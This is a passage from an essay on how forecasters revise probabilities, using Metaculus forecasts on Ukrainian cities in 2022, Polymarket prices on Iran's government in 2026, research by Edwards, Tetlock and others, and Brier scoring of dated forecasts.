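Forecasts on another question moved later still. Metaculus users estimated the chance that at least three of six big cities (Kyiv, Kharkiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol and Kherson) would fall by 1 June. Their estimate was 71% on 28 February and 70% on 14 March, though the odds of Kyiv falling collapsed in that fortnight. It was 53% a week later, and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reports 5%. Russia had taken Kherson at the start of March, which should have pushed the odds up. But Mariupol was already surrounded, so the question depended mostly on Kharkiv, where Russia was failing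 too. The forecasters were probably slow to apply what they had learned from one city to another.

Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) shows that the forecast probability of the invasion itself had instead risen, from 35% on 12 December to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February. The iodine reply cannot explain this climb, since a quiet day should slightly lower the chance of an invasion before a deadline. Each rise needed new evidence, and there was plenty as troops gathered and Washington published its warnings. But people who had first doubted the American agencies may also have changed their minds too slowly.

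### What research has found about forecasters

Psychologists first found that people revise too little. In experiments that Ward Edwards described in 1968, people knew that one bag held 700 red and 300 blue chips and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew 12 chips from one of the bags, replacing each, and got eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it was the mostly red bag between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

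Later experiments found overreaction as well. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) argued that people focus on how striking evidence is and neglect its quantity and the reliability of its source, so they make too much of a dramatic story from a doubtful witness and too little of a large, dull sample. Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), found that people move too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. If that carries over to war news, readers will overreact to an army's announcement that it has taken a town and underreact to the defenders' admission that they have lost it.

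In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how political experts revise their views. He asked them beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right, and if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. Experts whose predictions failed changed their minds less than he had calculated they should, and those who explained events by one big idea changed least. Many said that they had almost been right, or had only got the timing wrong.

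Tetlock and his colleagues then ran a four-year forecasting tournament. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 of its predictions, on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, while the least skilled tended to stick to their first answer or make rare, large changes. The small steps may not have caused the accuracy, since a person whose first estimate is good has less to correct. Under the hazard model, a forecast about a city under attack should also change often and in small steps until something dramatic happens.

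Arb, a research consultancy, reviewed studies comparing experts with practised amateurs and found them few and weak, according to Alexander's March post. In one study, the amateurs did better because the experts had not bothered to update their forecasts often enough. Being an expert therefore seems to matter less than having a reason to return to the question.

### Slow and quick commentators in 2022

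Samo Burja, an analyst of institutions, expected Russia to win, and the discussion under Zvi (2022), *Ukraine Post #9*, follows his statements. On 27 February, when others thought the tide was turning, he wrote that a Ukrainian victory would mean pushing the Russians back from the positions they had held the day before. He bet $100 that Russia would win within 50 days, at much worse odds than Metaculus gave, and lost. On 31 March he accepted that Russia would not win in that time, but he still thought a similar result within the year was most likely.

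Zvi thinks Burja was slow to revise his forecast because he had a detailed theory, in which a reformed army served a leader with a deep plan, and because he sold that analysis to clients. One reader defended him by arguing that, under Burja's own theory, an institution's health is hard to judge from outside, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the Russian army or state is in decline. That could justify making only a small revision to an estimate of Russia's long-term strength, but it is a poor defence of the 50-day forecast, which depended on whether this army could take this territory in seven weeks.

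The American commentator Richard Hanania changed his mind faster. On 2 February he put the chance of an invasion at 65%, when Metaculus had it at 49%, but he expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse as Afghanistan's had. Within days of the invasion he wrote that he had expected much less fighting. He added that he should have noticed how well Ukraine had held the line in the Donbas since 2014, evidence that he could have used in January.

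Quick revision looks good in these cases because Kyiv held. People can also go too far in the direction that has just proved right. Ben Hodges, a retired general who had been right about Ukraine's chances, thought in late 2022 that the country could retake Crimea by the following summer, but it did not.

### The odds on Iran's government

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket already had contracts on whether the government would fall by particular dates. Each contract pays a dollar if the government falls by its date, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of roughly 36%. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Markets Bet Against His Iran War* gives a price from that morning, and Crowdfund Insider's *Polymarket* (2026) gives three from a few days later. Two tracking pages, Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* (2026) and Orrery's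 *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* (2026), recorded the price in March and May.

| Date of the price in 2026 | The government falls by | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 31 December 2026 | 51% |
| Early March | 31 March 2026 | 17% |
| Early March | 30 June 2026 | 36% |
| Early March | 31 December 2026 | 47% |
| Mid-March | 30 June 2026 | About 30% |
| 2 May | 30 June 2026 | 7% |
| 8 June | 30 June 2026 | 1% |
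| 8 June | Probably 31 December 2026 | 13% |

The June prices come from Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). The article gives the last deadline as the end of 2027, but that year is probably wrong. "Before 2027" is easy to misread as "by the end of 2027", and the article's 28 February price for that contract, 55%, is close to the 51% for the end of 2026. The article also wrongly describes prices as the percentage of gamblers who expected each result.

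The three early March prices show that traders already thought the government would be much safer if it lasted through the first shock, as in the model of the city. The prices implied that, out of 100 possible futures, the government would fall by the end of March in 17, between April and June in 19, and between July and December in 11. If it survived March, its chance of falling in the next three months was therefore 19 in 83, or 23%. If it survived June, its chance of falling in the following six months was 11 in 64, or 17%.

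If the risk was spread evenly within each period, survival alone should have brought the 30 June contract down to 30% by mid-March, and the price did fall to that level. By 2 May, survival alone implied about 15%, but the price was 7%. By 8 June, it implied 22% for the end-of-year contract, which was priced at 13%. Traders were also responding to news, most obviously that the heavy bombing had stopped in April without an uprising.

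One of the rare large jumps happened on a different contract. According to Crowdfund Insider, the price for Khamenei to be out as supreme leader by 28 February rose from about 1.9% before his death was announced to 100% afterward. The 1.9% price may still have been reasonable, since outsiders did not know that an attack was hours away.

Prices like these are still imperfect forecasts. Bloomberg's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) found that small bettors dominated the biggest contract on Khamenei. Betting against an unlikely event also ties up money for months to earn a few cents, so contracts on such events are often overpriced. A difference between 1% and 3% may therefore mean little, though a drop from 36% to 7% is informative.

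### Giving a forecast a date and a score

The forecast that "the regime will fall soon" is hard to disprove because "soon" has no fixed meaning. Suppose an analyst means that the risk is 5% a month, while a sceptic thinks it is 5% a year. The government would have a 54% chance of lasting a year if the analyst is right and a 95% chance if the sceptic is. If it lasts the year, the odds on the analyst's view relative to the sceptic's should therefore fall by over 40%. But if she never says what "soon" means, nobody can hold her to that reduction, and she can repeat the forecast unchanged a year later.

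A date lets readers check a forecast. Burja could extend his forecast of victory from 50 days to a year, but he still lost his $100 bet. The later date was a new forecast that deserved its own bet. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist blogger, had predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week, so by early March his readers could see that he had been wrong.

A forecast with a date and a probability can also be scored. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Metaculus's 69% forecast on 28 February that Kyiv would fall scores 0.48, and its 14% forecast two weeks later scores 0.02. Polymarket's 36% forecast that the Iranian government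 would fall by 30 June scores 0.13.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance and says so expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she expects a worse score of 0.40.

Scores also measure speed if they are calculated daily and averaged, as in Tetlock's tournament. On the Kyiv question, a forecaster who moved from 69% to 14% a week later than a rival would have added 0.10 to her average over the 32 days. But a single question can reward overreaction. In the model, the right forecast on day 20 is 26%. Someone who hastily decides that the army is weak and says 5% will get a better score if the city stands, 0.003 against 0.07. Over many such cities, the forecaster who says 26% averages 0.19, the one who says 5% averages 0.24, and one still saying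 79% averages about 0.47. Judging forecasters therefore takes dozens of questions, and the forecasters must all have answered the same ones, because easy questions give everybody good scores.

Even a question with a deadline needs exact wording. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that on 3 March traders were still arguing over whether Khamenei had been "out" by 28 February, after betting more than $115 million on the contract. A Metaculus question about Russian troops in Kyiv in 2022 also ended without a clear answer, and users had a separate question on whether it would end that way.

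With a single deadline, an analyst who says that a government will fall within a year gets the same bad score whether it falls a week late or lasts for decades. Forecasting for several dates, as in the three Polymarket contracts, reduces this problem. It also shows whether the forecaster expects the danger to grow or fade, so readers know in advance how much each quiet month should change her mind.
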